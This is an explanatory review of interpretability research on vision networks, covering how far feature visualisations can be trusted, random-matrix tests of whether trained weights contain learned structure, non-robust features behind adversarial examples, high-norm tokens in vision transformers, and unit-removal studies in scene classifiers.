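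A middle-layer unit has no labelled class, so there is no ready set of photographs to compare with its synthetic image. A researcher could instead use the unit's top dataset examples and compare activations only in the layers before it. If unit 212 detects bicycle wheels and the stripes in its synthetic image are an artefact, photographs of wheels should activate earlier units for curves and spokes, while the synthetic image should activate mostly units for stripes. If the unit detects the ripple in scanned pages, the synthetic image and the scans should activate many of the same earlier units.

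The comparison would be harder for a unit that responds to both cats and cars. Its top photographs would differ so much from one another that *w* might be barely higher than *d*. The researcher would have to group the photographs first, then compare the synthetic image with each group.

The score is evidence about whether the network handles photographs in the way the picture suggests. A picture with a low score can still contain something learned, because the search for "cat" follows gradients through trained weights and may combine learned features in an odd way. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how neural networks process natural images, but their evidence covers ten outputs of one network and one way of making the images. They acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

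A synthetic image can pass the test of being processed like a photograph and still mislead viewers about what a unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hypothetical network trained only on photographs of cows on grass, in which one unit detects grass. If that unit's synthetic image were a realistic cow on grass, it would pass, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Dataset examples pass automatically because they are photographs.

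### Later methods

*Feature Accentuation*, which starts its search from a photograph, applies a version of the check to its own images, using Pearson correlation averaged over all layers. Conventional synthetic images again did poorly. The paper's own images did better than photographs, because they resembled photographs of their class more closely than those photographs resembled one another.

Part of this success is built into the method. If *x*₀ is the starting photograph, the search maximises

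(activation for *x*) − λ · ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*₀)‖

where *h* gives the activations in a chosen layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty directly rewards activations like those of a photograph. When *Feature Accentuation* removed it, the images drifted towards the low scores of conventional ones. A strong penalty kept similarity high in early layers but lowered it in later ones, and the best results came from a moderate setting. With a strong enough penalty, even an image for a unit with random weights would pass, because it would barely differ from the photograph.

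A synthetic image can score higher than photographs without being more natural. Suppose 30% of the variance in each photograph's activations comes from features shared by its class and the rest is particular to that photograph. Two photographs of the class have a correlation of 0.3. Doubling the shared part in one of them raises the correlation to 0.6/√1.9, or about 0.44. An exaggerated image of a cat can therefore correlate more strongly with the average cat photograph than a real photograph of a cat does.

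Starting from a photograph can also mislead. "School bus" was among the outputs that a photograph of an iguana suppressed most, but the method could still turn parts of the iguana into something like a bus. A viewer might conclude that the network had detected a bus in the photograph. *Feature Accentuation* therefore adds a mask that hides changes in regions that contributed little to the output. In a small test, people made slightly more correct predictions with its images than with dataset examples, but the difference was smaller than the standard error of either score.

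Fel and colleagues ran a related test on MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave in the image. They used the network's intermediate layers to measure the distance between synthetic images for output units and photographs of the same class. For the transformer ViT, the distance was 1,097 with MACO and 1,817 with the Fourier recipe, and it was also smaller with MACO on the two other networks. They don't report the distance between photographs of the same class, so MACO's images may still be far from photographs. In their version of the covered-square test, also on output units, MACO images helped people significantly more than Fourier images did, and Fourier images didn't help significantly more than no pictures.

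VITAL goes further by matching the activations of reference photographs during the search, so a high score on the layer-by-layer check would mainly show that the search worked. Among other measures, Görgün and colleagues took activations from the last layer before the output for five breeds of dog and plotted them in two dimensions. The Fourier images collapsed onto one point, away from all the photographs, while VITAL's fell in the middle of the photographs of the correct breeds. Images from DeepInversion, another method that uses statistics of activations, also fell among the correct breeds, although people could hardly see a dog in them. An image that looks like noise to people can therefore still produce activations similar to those of photographs.

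Görgün and colleagues also tested 90 units inside ResNet50, measuring how often a synthetic image activated a unit more than one of its top 50 photographs did. This happened in 31% of comparisons for the Fourier recipe, 26% for MACO and 56% for VITAL. Fourier and MACO images therefore usually activated a unit no more strongly than its top photographs did. This conflicts with Geirhos and colleagues' observation that synthetic images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. Differences in settings, such as the amount of cropping and noise during the search, could explain the conflict. The test measured only the unit's own activation, so it remains unclear whether the layers before a unit inside the network process synthetic images as they process photographs.

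### What the extremes leave open

Even if a search found the images that activate a unit most and least, along with both activations, a viewer would know very little about how the unit responds to the images in between.

Two units could have activations that depend only on *x*, the share of a wheel that is visible in an image. The first unit's activation is *x* and the second's is *x*¹⁰. Both activations range from 0 when no wheel is visible to 1 when the whole wheel is visible, so the units have identical pictures and extreme values. But when half the wheel is visible, the first unit's activation is 0.5 and the second's is about 0.001, because the second responds only when almost the whole wheel is visible.

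Someone who knows only the extremes has to make the same prediction for both units. At *x* = 0.5, the units differ by almost 0.5, so the prediction must be wrong by about 0.25 or more for one of them. That person also cannot reliably tell whether the activation is closer to its maximum or its minimum, because with 80% of the wheel visible, the first unit is at 0.8 and the second at 0.11.

A more extreme pair of units gives the general result. One stays at 0 until half the wheel is visible, then rises steadily to 1. The other rises to 1 by the halfway point and stays there. At *x* = 0.5 their activations are 0 and 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Always guessing 0.5 is never wrong by more than that. So in the worst case, knowing where the extremes occur is no better than knowing only their values and guessing halfway between them.

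Geirhos and colleagues prove that a pair like this exists for any extremes, unless the unit's activation never changes. A large enough neural network can compute both functions exactly, so knowing that the unit belongs to a network does not help. They then ask whether other knowledge about the unit would:

| What the viewer also knows about the unit | What the extremes guarantee |
|---|---|
| It belongs to a neural network | No better than the midpoint |
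| Its activation is made up of straight-line pieces | No better than the midpoint |
| Its activation never falls as the inputs rise, or never rises | No better than the midpoint |
| Its activation is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards | The worst error is at least a quarter of the range |
| Its activation can change only at a limited rate | Better than the midpoint only if the limit is known and low enough |
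| It is a weighted sum of several pixels | Exact prediction in some cases, no better than the midpoint in others |
| It is a weighted sum of a single input | Exact prediction |

Knowing that a function is convex may help very little in predicting its value. The functions *x*, *x*¹⁰ and *x*¹⁰⁰⁰ are all convex, but at *x* = 0.99 the first is 0.99 and the last is about 0.00004. A single prediction for both must therefore be wrong by almost 0.5 for at least one of them.

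A limit on the rate of change can be much more useful. If a unit's activation goes from 0 to 1 as *x* does, and its slope can never exceed 1, the activation must equal *x*. This rules out *x*¹⁰, whose slope reaches 10. But if the slope can be 2 or more, in the worst case we can again do no better than guess the midpoint. Geirhos and colleagues note that activations tend to change more slowly in networks trained to resist adversarial examples. This fits the earlier finding that synthetic images helped people more with such a network, though nobody has shown that its limit is low enough for a guarantee.

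Weighted sums are a surprising entry, since earlier sections showed that the best image for such a unit reproduces its weights. That result holds when the search limits the overall strength of the image, whereas the theorem lets each pixel take any value from 0 to 1. For example, one unit might compute the value of a pixel *p*, and another might compute 1 − *q*, where *q* is a second pixel. Both units reach their minimum of 0 when *p* is black and *q* is white, and their maximum of 1 when the colours are swapped. But if both pixels are white, the first unit gives 1 and the second gives 0. Limiting the image's overall strength would reveal both weights, and Geirhos and colleagues agree that such a constraint could make predictions reliable for weighted sums.

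### Worst cases and ordinary units

The theorem shows that for every unit a viewer predicts well, there could be another with the same extremes that the viewer predicts badly. It doesn't show that training produces both equally often. Suppose 90 of 100 units behave like *x* and ten like *x*¹⁰. When 80% of the wheel is visible, a viewer who always predicts *x* is wrong by 0.07 on average, while one who always guesses the midpoint is wrong by 0.31. The worst error from predicting *x*, on the ten *x*¹⁰ units, is still 0.69.

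The standard in the theorem is also the largest error over all possible images, including static that the network would never receive in use. A viewer could correctly predict the response to every photograph and still fail by this standard.

Because of these limits, the theorem is compatible with the experiments in which people predicted units' responses better than chance. The task in those experiments was also easier, because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's range. Accuracy dropped sharply with less extreme photographs, as one would expect if the visualisations reveal little about the middle of that range.

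Geirhos and colleagues reply that a viewer cannot know in advance which units are predictable. They argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often training produces such functions. Answering that would require a theory of which functions networks learn from realistic data.

The researchers looked for a sign of which units are predictable. For 84 units in InceptionV1, they started searches from the unit's top photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned between the first few steps. People had been somewhat better at predicting units whose searches started straighter, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning angle and accuracy. The correlation weakened when the researchers included the whole search, and a second measure of straightness had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02). They call the evidence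 preliminary, and it is too weak to use for deciding which pictures to trust.

### Exploration and confirmation

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images for exploration, not confirmation. If a unit's synthetic image looks like a wheel, that is a good reason to test the unit on images of wheels, half-hidden wheels and other round objects. The unit's responses can support or refute the idea that it detects wheels, whereas a second, clearer synthetic image of a wheel would add little. They also advise combining synthetic images with dataset examples and other methods, and running the layer-by-layer check on any new method of generating the images.

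An image that fails the check can still be useful for exploration. Fel and colleagues point out that an image may have to differ statistically from photographs to expose a spurious feature, one the network relies on although it has no real connection to the class. A method that makes every image resemble a photograph could hide such a feature.

Relying on feature visualisations for confirmation is especially risky when someone else trained the model, because the model's owner can change the images almost however they like without changing the model's normal behaviour.

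## Learned patterns that look like noise to people

Training strengthens whatever improves the network's output, whether or not people can recognise it, so a unit whose visualisation looks like noise may still have learned something.

### Trained and random filters

A network's first-layer weights apply to pixels, so researchers can display each filter directly as a small image. *Convergent Learning* (2015) describes how networks trained on photographs tend to learn blobs of colour and edges at various angles in this layer. *Transfusion* (2019) compares filters trained on ImageNet with random filters whose weights have the same mean and variance. Only the trained filters contain Gabor patterns, short sets of stripes that fade out at the sides.

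The difference is harder to see in small filters. Many networks use filters of three by three pixels, which leaves little room for a stripe. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, therefore measured all the filters in a layer together. They took the principal components of small image patches, which range from broad changes in brightness to fine differences between neighbouring pixels. For each component *uᵢ* they computed

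*eᵢ*² = average over all filters *w* of (*w*·*uᵢ*)²

For two-pixel patches, a filter with weights 0.5 and −0.3 contributes 0.02 to shared brightness and 0.32 to the difference between the pixels. Chowers and Weiss call the full list of values the layer's energy profile.

Filters that look like static individually can be clearly non-random as a group. Random starting weights favour no component, so their profile is flat apart from sampling error, which is about 18% of each *eᵢ*² with 64 filters. After training, the profile peaks at intermediate frequencies and is low at both ends. In VGG11 networks trained on CIFAR-10, trained profiles from different random starts correlated at 0.99 with one another but at −0.13 with the profile before training.

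Chowers and Weiss derived the profile for a simplified network that leaves negative sums unchanged. After *t* training steps of size η,

*eᵢ* ∝ [1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ] / λᵢ

where λᵢ² is the average squared strength of component *i* in the training patches. Suppose ηλᵢ² is 0.5 for a broad component, 0.01 for an intermediate one and 0.0001 for a fine one. After 100 steps, their relative values are 1.4, 6.3 and 1.0, so the intermediate component dominates. The formula assumes that labels are unrelated to single components, and it also fits the profiles of ordinary ResNet and VGG networks well. Training on random labels gives nearly the same profile.

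A deep network can perform well without learned structure in its first layer. When Chowers and Weiss froze random filters in the first layer and trained only the later layers, deep networks did about as well as fully trained ones. Later layers can learn to use random filters, so a filter that looks like static may matter to the network even if training never changed it.

In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) looked for random layers on a much larger scale, using 1.4 billion 3-by-3 filters from 647 trained networks. They used entropy to measure how evenly the variation among each layer's filters was spread over nine principal components. Entropy is 0 if one component accounts for all the variation and 0.95 if all nine contribute equally. They then generated random layers and set a threshold just below the entropies of those layers. For 4,096 filters, the threshold is also about 0.95.

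The average trained layer had an entropy of 0.69, equivalent to about five equally strong components. Low entropy is good evidence that a layer isn't purely random, but high entropy is ambiguous because learned filters can also be diverse. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had higher entropy than ordinary ones, which Gavrikov and Keuper interpret as a sign of more varied filters.

### An exact range for random weights

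Weights in deeper layers can't be displayed as pixels. But mathematicians know in detail how large matrices of random numbers behave, so researchers can use such matrices as a null model for a whole layer's weights.

A layer's weights form a table *W* with one row per unit and one column per input. A singular value decomposition splits *W* into parts. Each part measures how strongly one pattern is present in the inputs, multiplies the result by a number called its singular value, and produces a pattern across the units. Suppose one unit has weights 2 and 2 and another has weights 1 and 1. If the two input values are equal and the input has a norm of 1, the output has a norm of 3.16. If one input value is the negative of the other, the output is 0. The singular values of *W* are therefore 3.16 and 0.

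The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the singular values of a large random table. If the table is *n* by *m*, with *m* no larger than *n*, and its entries are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, nearly all its singular values lie between

σ√*n* · (1 − √(*m*/*n*)) and σ√*n* · (1 + √(*m*/*n*))

*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) examines a layer with 512 inputs and 512 units. The layer's starting rule gives each weight a variance of 2/(512 + 512), or 1/512, so σ√*n* is 1 and the range for random singular values is 0 to 2. The largest singular value of a random table this size exceeds 2.004 only about one time in ten, so a value of 3 would be overwhelming evidence against purely random weights. In the same network's first layer, with 3,072 inputs and 512 units, the range is 0.77 to 1.84, so a singular value can also be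 too small to be random.

Suppose training adds a single pattern with singular value θ to the random weights of the 512-by-512 layer. If θ is greater than 1, one singular value leaves the range and appears at about θ + 1/θ, which is 2.5 when θ = 2. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) corrects for this kind of shift by reducing the large singular values as well as removing the small ones.

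The random weights also distort the learned pattern. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) gives a formula for the squared cosine similarity between a learned pattern and the one recovered from the trained weights. For a square layer with σ√*n* = 1, it simplifies to 1 − 1/θ², which is 0.75 when θ is 2 but only 0.31 when θ is 1.2. A picture of a direction just outside the random range could therefore look mostly like noise even though the direction contains something learned.

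A unit can also learn a lot without moving any singular value outside the range. Suppose training changes only unit 212 in this layer. Its random weights have a norm of about 1, and training adds a pattern with a norm of 0.9. When an input of norm 1 matches the pattern, the learned part adds 0.9 to the activation, while the random part typically adds or subtracts only about 0.04. Unit 212 now detects the pattern well, but the layer's singular values still look random because θ is below 1.

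### What trained image networks contain

After Thamm and colleagues trained their network on CIFAR-10, most singular values still followed a modified version of the Marchenko–Pastur law, with a few larger ones outside it. The modified version has an extra adjustable parameter, so it fits more easily than the exact law. They also tested whether the entries of each input pattern followed a bell curve, as they would in a random table. Only the patterns with the largest singular values clearly failed this test. They found similar results in the layers they examined of AlexNet and VGG19, both trained on ImageNet.

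Newer studies found that the number of singular values outside the random range varies a lot between layers. In an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, Nishikawa and colleagues counted only 10 of 4,096 above the range in one late layer, perhaps because the dataset has ten classes. In the third convolutional layer, they counted 85 or 89 of 576, depending on how they estimated the noise.

*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2026) reports the singular values of two layers from the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16. In one layer, 99.73% of the singular values, all but about two of 768, fell inside the range that the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts for a random matrix. In the other, 73% did, but the law fitted that layer poorly, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

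What falls inside the range can still be learned. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a network trained to copy another network whose weights are random. A perfect copy has learned all its weights, yet they look completely random because they match the random weights of the original.

They also trained a network under settings that allowed only small changes to its weights. Training hardly changed its singular values, but the network classified 50.4% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 55.2% for a network trained normally. Resetting one layer to its starting weights lowered accuracy to 42.3%, so the changes to that layer had been useful even though its singular values looked random. Subtracting the starting weights from the trained ones exposed some of the learned structure, but this requires a saved copy of the starting weights.

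Another approach is to remove the supposed noise and measure how accuracy changes. Berlyand and colleagues used the edge of the random range to decide what to remove from ViT-B/16. After they removed half the weights and briefly retrained the network, its ImageNet accuracy was 82.57%, compared with 85.11% for the full network. Removing the smallest weights instead gave 81.67%. The random range was therefore a useful guide, but they do not claim that every direction below its edge is noise.

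Language models show larger losses. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) removed as many singular values from below the edge in LLaMA-2-7B as there were above it, choosing them at random. The model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 45.8% to 32.9%, where guessing gives 25%. This does not prove that training created the removed structure, because later layers may have learned to rely on the original random weights, as they did in the experiment with frozen filters.

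*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) gives more direct evidence. It compares the input patterns in language models' weights with the main patterns in the activations those weights receive. In one layer of BERT, input patterns with singular values above or below the range expected from random weights matched the activations well, while those inside the range matched much less. Even input patterns that the weights barely amplify can therefore be learned.

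### Patterns that predict labels but people cannot see

Weights that look like static can be useful to a classifier because thousands of tiny differences between images can add up. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines two properties that separate such patterns from ones people can see. Let *y* be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let *f*(*x*) be the value of a feature of image *x*, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

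- A feature is useful if the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) is above 0.
- It is robustly useful if the average stays above 0 even after someone makes the most damaging small change allowed to each image.

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. In an invented example, each image has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1. A fixed, scattered pattern shifts every value in one class up or down by 0.01, and the shifts are reversed in the other class. The values also vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, so no viewer would notice the pattern.

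If a unit added up all the values with the right signs, the average total for each class would be 30.7 from the midpoint, with random variation of only 11.1. The unit could identify the class 99.7% of the time. But changing every value by 0.02 could reverse the pattern and make the unit wrong 99.7% of the time. The unit's weights are a scattered mixture of plus and minus signs, so an accurate picture of what it learned would look like static.

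Ilyas and colleagues tested whether ordinary photographs contain such patterns. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, and changed the pixels very slightly until a trained network classified it as another class, such as "cat". They then labelled the altered image "cat" and repeated the process to make a training set. To people, the images looked almost unchanged and wrongly labelled.

In one experiment, a network was trained on images whose labels matched nothing that people could see in them. It still achieved good accuracy when tested on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

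In one version of the training set, each new class was chosen at random. In another, every original class always received the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled as cats. A network that learned from visible shapes would then call ordinary dogs cats and get almost every answer wrong. To answer correctly, a network had to rely more on the tiny changes than on the shapes.

### Why robust networks give clearer pictures

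In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used a search much like those that make synthetic images. Starting from an unrelated photograph, they changed the pixels until the activations just before a network's output matched those for a target photograph. When the network had been trained to resist small changes, the results kept the visible content of the target. With an ordinary network, the results looked more like the starting photograph. But a new network trained on those images with the targets' labels did well on ordinary test photographs, so the images contained a lot of information about the target class that people could not see.

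Adversarial training teaches a network to resist altered images by making the most damaging allowed change to each image before the network learns from it. In the invented example, a change of 0.02 per value makes the scattered pattern worse than useless. The network has to find features that survive such changes, which are more likely to be shapes and parts that people recognise. This helps explain why, in the study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, synthetic images from a resistant ResNet-50 were more useful to people than those from ordinary networks.

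The clearer pictures, however, show the features of a different network. If a unit in the resistant network appears to detect wheels, a unit in the ordinary network may rely on a pattern that people cannot see. Using a stronger image prior on the ordinary network does not solve this. Ilyas and colleagues warn that priors can hide patterns that are meaningful to the network, and a total variation penalty would suppress the scattered pattern in the example.

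### Objections to the relabelling experiment

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered several researchers' published objections in *Discussion and Author Responses*. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Gabriel Goh showed that the tiny changes can also contain traces of visible features. Suppose a visible feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the changes can move it by 0.1. With random new labels, the original feature is unrelated to the label, but the changes can make the two match by up to 0.1 on average, and a network might learn from that.

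The version with fixed wrong labels largely avoids this problem. If cats and dogs always swap labels, the feature's average match with the new label starts at −1. A change of 0.1 can raise it only to −0.9, so the visible feature still strongly predicts the opposite of the new label.

Wallace (2019) found in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a network could do well on ordinary photographs after training on unmodified images with entirely wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues reply that such labels can contain useful information when they come from another network's mistakes. For example, a network might label a horse on a green background "frog" because many frog photographs are green, and a new network could learn the same association. Wallace's result therefore means that a network's correct answers after training on wrong labels are not enough to show that it learned invisible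 patterns. But information from another network's mistakes cannot explain the fixed version of the Ilyas experiment, where the labels would teach only the wrong classes without the tiny changes to the images.

Preetum Nakkiran raised a different objection by constructing adversarial examples that did not fool other networks. New networks could not learn useful features from them either. Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples arise from errors in a particular network, caused for instance by too little training data. They claim only that other examples exploit patterns that predict the labels.

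Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer wrote that networks can learn to classify images using only fine detail that looks meaningless to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss such patterns because their eyesight is not sharp enough or they cannot take in details scattered across a whole image.

Later work has tried to separate the possible causes of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use non-robust features from those that exploit abrupt changes in a network's error as the image changes. It does this by testing each example on networks trained from other random starts. An example that affects many of these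 networks probably uses a pattern in the data rather than a quirk of one network.

Separately trained copies of a network could help show whether a synthetic image that looks like static reflects learned structure. If an image made to raise one network's "cat" output also raises that output in the copies, the static probably contains something about cats that all of them learned. If it works only on the original network, it may exploit a quirk of that network. Internal units would be harder to test this way because a researcher would first have to find matching units in each copy. The test would also need untrained copies as a control.

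### Bright specks in vision transformers

Noise-like patterns also appear when researchers display a vision transformer's activations across an image. The transformer represents each patch of the image as a list of numbers called a token, and a feature map shows the norm of each token at its patch's position. In many encoders, a few tokens have norms far above the rest and appear as bright specks, often in plain areas such as the background.

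In 2024, Timothée Darcet and colleagues proposed that large transformers use these patches as storage. A patch of empty sky contains little information that its neighbours lack, so the network can replace its local content with information about the whole image. To give the network somewhere else to store this information, they added registers, which are extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image.

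*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) tested these claims on several encoders. In DINOv2-G, the largest DINOv2 model, high-norm tokens were about 2.5 times as likely as ordinary ones to occur in areas where neighbouring patches looked alike. They also contained much less local information. A simple classifier could identify the exact position of 45.5% of ordinary tokens, but only 7.6% of high-norm tokens.

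The researchers then trained classifiers to identify the subject of a whole ImageNet photograph from a single token:

| Encoder | Summary token | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 81.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| DeiT3-M | 81.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 75.8% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DINOv2-S | 74.8% | 55.6% | 57.0% |

In the first three encoders, a speck in a plain area contains more information about the photograph's subject than an ordinary patch does. DINOv2-S has no visible specks. Baxevanakis and colleagues defined high-norm tokens as the 2% with the highest norms in each encoder, so every encoder has a high-norm group even if no tokens stand out. In DINOv2-S, this group is just the upper end of the normal range, which makes DINOv2-S a useful comparison.

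The specks also appear in OpenCLIP-B and the small DeiT3-S, although Darcet and colleagues had suggested that they were limited to very large models. The original DINO is also a vision transformer but has none, so the basic architecture cannot be the only cause. Differences in training probably matter, but Baxevanakis and colleagues say that the mechanism remains unclear.

High-norm tokens can behave differently in other kinds of transformer. In PVT-b2, which reduces the image's resolution in stages, the classifier identified their position 100% of the time, which could happen if they always appeared in the same place. They were also worse than ordinary tokens for identifying the photograph's subject.

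Registers removed the artefacts from DINOv2-G's attention maps, which show how strongly the summary token draws on each patch. They improved classification accuracy only slightly, by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points across the four sizes of DINOv2. Registers therefore matter most to people who need clean maps, for example to locate objects. An encoder without high-norm tokens may not need them.

An attention map can also contain a bright speck where the feature map has none. Baxevanakis and colleagues saw this in DINOv2-L, so a researcher should check the token's norm before concluding that a speck in an attention map marks a high-norm token.

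### What the specks carry

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, 2026) reached a different conclusion about the content of high-norm tokens. They trained sparse autoencoders on tokens from two versions of DINOv2-small, with and without registers. A language model then described each feature based on the nine patches that activated it most. Features from registers seemed to represent objects and other high-level content, while those from high-norm tokens seemed to represent backgrounds and textures.

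The choice of pictures could explain much of this difference. High-norm tokens tend to sit in plain areas, so their patches show sky, walls or grass regardless of what information the tokens contain. A token might store that there is a dog elsewhere in the photograph, but its patch would still show only grass. Showing the whole photographs would reveal whether they all contain dogs.

These tokens may also be ordinary ones with slightly larger norms rather than true high-norm tokens. Varma and colleagues selected the top 2.37% by norm in layer 8 of DINOv2-small, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real outliers in the final layer of a DINOv2 model of the same size.

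Varma and colleagues then switched off the five most active features in each type of token. For registers, the similarity between the encoder's normal and altered output fell by 48%, compared with 0.3% for high-norm tokens. Yet switching off the five least active register features reduced the similarity by 47%, so the damage did not depend on what the features represented. Replacing one whole register with its average value had almost no effect, but replacing two caused a large drop. The registers are clearly important to this encoder, but the experiment does not show that their importance comes from the objects they seem to represent.

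The same confusion can arise with a unit's dataset examples. If the patches that most activate a unit are all blank sky, the unit may respond to plain blue areas, or to information about a bird that the encoder has stored in those patches. A researcher can mark any tokens with unusually high norms and check whether the full photographs contain birds. If they all do, the researcher can then test the unit on photographs with similar skies but no birds.

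## Changing the network: removed units and planted features

Two encoders could have the same weights in every layer up to and including unit 212. Every picture of the unit would then be the same, because a unit's activation depends only on what comes before it. But one encoder's later layers might use the activation to recognise scanned pages, while the other's multiply it by 0. To tell the encoders apart, a researcher has to examine or change what happens after the unit.

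The usual way to change the network is to remove a unit, which means fixing its activation at one value for every image and measuring how the network's output changes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at 0, probably because many units are normally at 0. If a unit has an activation of 5 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest, setting it to 0 changes its activation for only a tenth of the images, while setting it to its average of 0.5 changes it for all of them.

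### Removing units from a scene classifier

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used Network Dissection to label each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer with its best-matching concept. For each kind of scene, they ranked the units by how much setting each one alone to 0 reduced accuracy on the training images. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on new photographs.

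The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" were labelled as snow, mountains, houses and trees. In the table, accuracy for ski resorts measures how well the network tells them apart from all other scenes, where guessing would score 50%. Guessing among all 365 scenes would score 0.27%.

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy across all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
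| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network therefore needs those 20 units to recognise ski resorts, and it recognises them almost as well with only those 20 from the layer. The pattern held for other scenes. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

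The 20 units also help the network recognise scenes other than ski resorts. Overall accuracy is an average over 365 scene categories, so misclassifying every ski resort image would lower it by at most 100/365, or 0.27 percentage points. It fell by 0.7 points, so accuracy must have fallen on other scenes too, perhaps ones with snow or mountains.

These results are stronger evidence that the network uses these units than that their labels are correct. Bau and colleagues chose the units because removing them caused damage, then noticed that the labels made sense. Many labels would seem to suit a ski resort, including sky, people and fences. Predicting the damage from the labels would be more convincing.

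In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained five copies of AlexNet to classify scenes, each from a different random start. They used units from three of the copies to fit a simple classifier that predicted which scene category would lose the most accuracy if a unit were removed, based on how well the unit matched each labelled concept. On units from the other two copies, the classifier was right 38.7% of the time. Guessing would be right 0.27% of the time if all 365 scene categories were equally likely to be the worst hit. A unit's match with concepts such as "bed" or "water" therefore contains information about what the network uses the unit for.

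### Why selective units can seem unimportant

Morcos and colleagues had reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They measured how selective each unit was for a class:

selectivity = (*h* − *r*)/(*h* + *r*)

Here *h* is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and *r* is its average for all other classes. The value is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. They then removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's overall error rose.

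Selective units were no more important than others. In a network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, and in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet the researchers found no relationship. They warned that studying highly selective units, or synthetic images made for single units, might be misleading.

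The two conclusions are compatible because the studies measured different kinds of damage. When Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that responded to beds, accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Averaged over all 365 scene categories, those two losses come to about 0.1 points, and overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%. Removing another unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, at least half its original value, but that accounts for only 0.14 points of overall loss.

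Removing a more selective unit can do less overall damage. Suppose one unit's average activation is 1 for waterfalls and 0.1 for everything else, while another's is 10 for waterfalls and 5 for everything else, giving selectivities of 0.82 and 0.33. Removing the first barely changes the network's response to most images, while removing the second changes its response to nearly all of them. Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units from their AlexNet tended to do less damage overall but more damage to the worst-hit class.

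Morcos and colleagues also point out that they tested selectivity for classes, not for features such as curves or fur. A curve detector that is equally active for dogs, clocks and cars would score 0 on their measure, even if its visualisation were clear and the network relied on it heavily.

### Comparing with matched removals

Looking at the worst-hit class can mislead, because some class will always be the worst hit, even by chance. Suppose removing a unit changes whether the network is right on ten of the 200 test photographs in each class, with gains and losses equally likely. A typical class's accuracy would rise or fall by about 1.6 percentage points, but the worst of 365 classes would lose nearly 5. Chance could therefore explain a drop of 5 points in the worst-hit class, but a drop of 50 is far too large.

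Removing random units shows how much damage to expect from removal itself. Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, each time choosing the one that most lowered accuracy for a particular scene. Removing five units lowered accuracy for that scene by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect. But this comparison is biased towards the chosen units, because the procedure searched for the most damaging ones. A better comparison is with the most damaging random directions, found by the same search.

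Their rotation test comes closer to this. They rotated the layer's axes at random, set one rotated axis to 0 and rotated back, which removes a random mixture of units. They did this for every rotated axis and recorded the worst-hit class each time, as they had for single units. In AlexNet and ResNet-18, removing a single unit damaged the worst-hit class more than removing a random mixture did. Training had therefore concentrated information about particular classes in single units, which agrees with the earlier finding that rotation destroys matches with labelled concepts.

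The match still isn't perfect. Removing a unit that is usually at 0 changes nothing on most images, while a random mixture is nonzero on almost every image. A closer control for a snow unit would be another unit in the same layer that is active about as often and as strongly, and has weights of similar size. Zhou and colleagues found that the total size of a unit's weights also predicted the damage from removing it, so without this matching a researcher could mistake a unit with large weights for a meaningful one.

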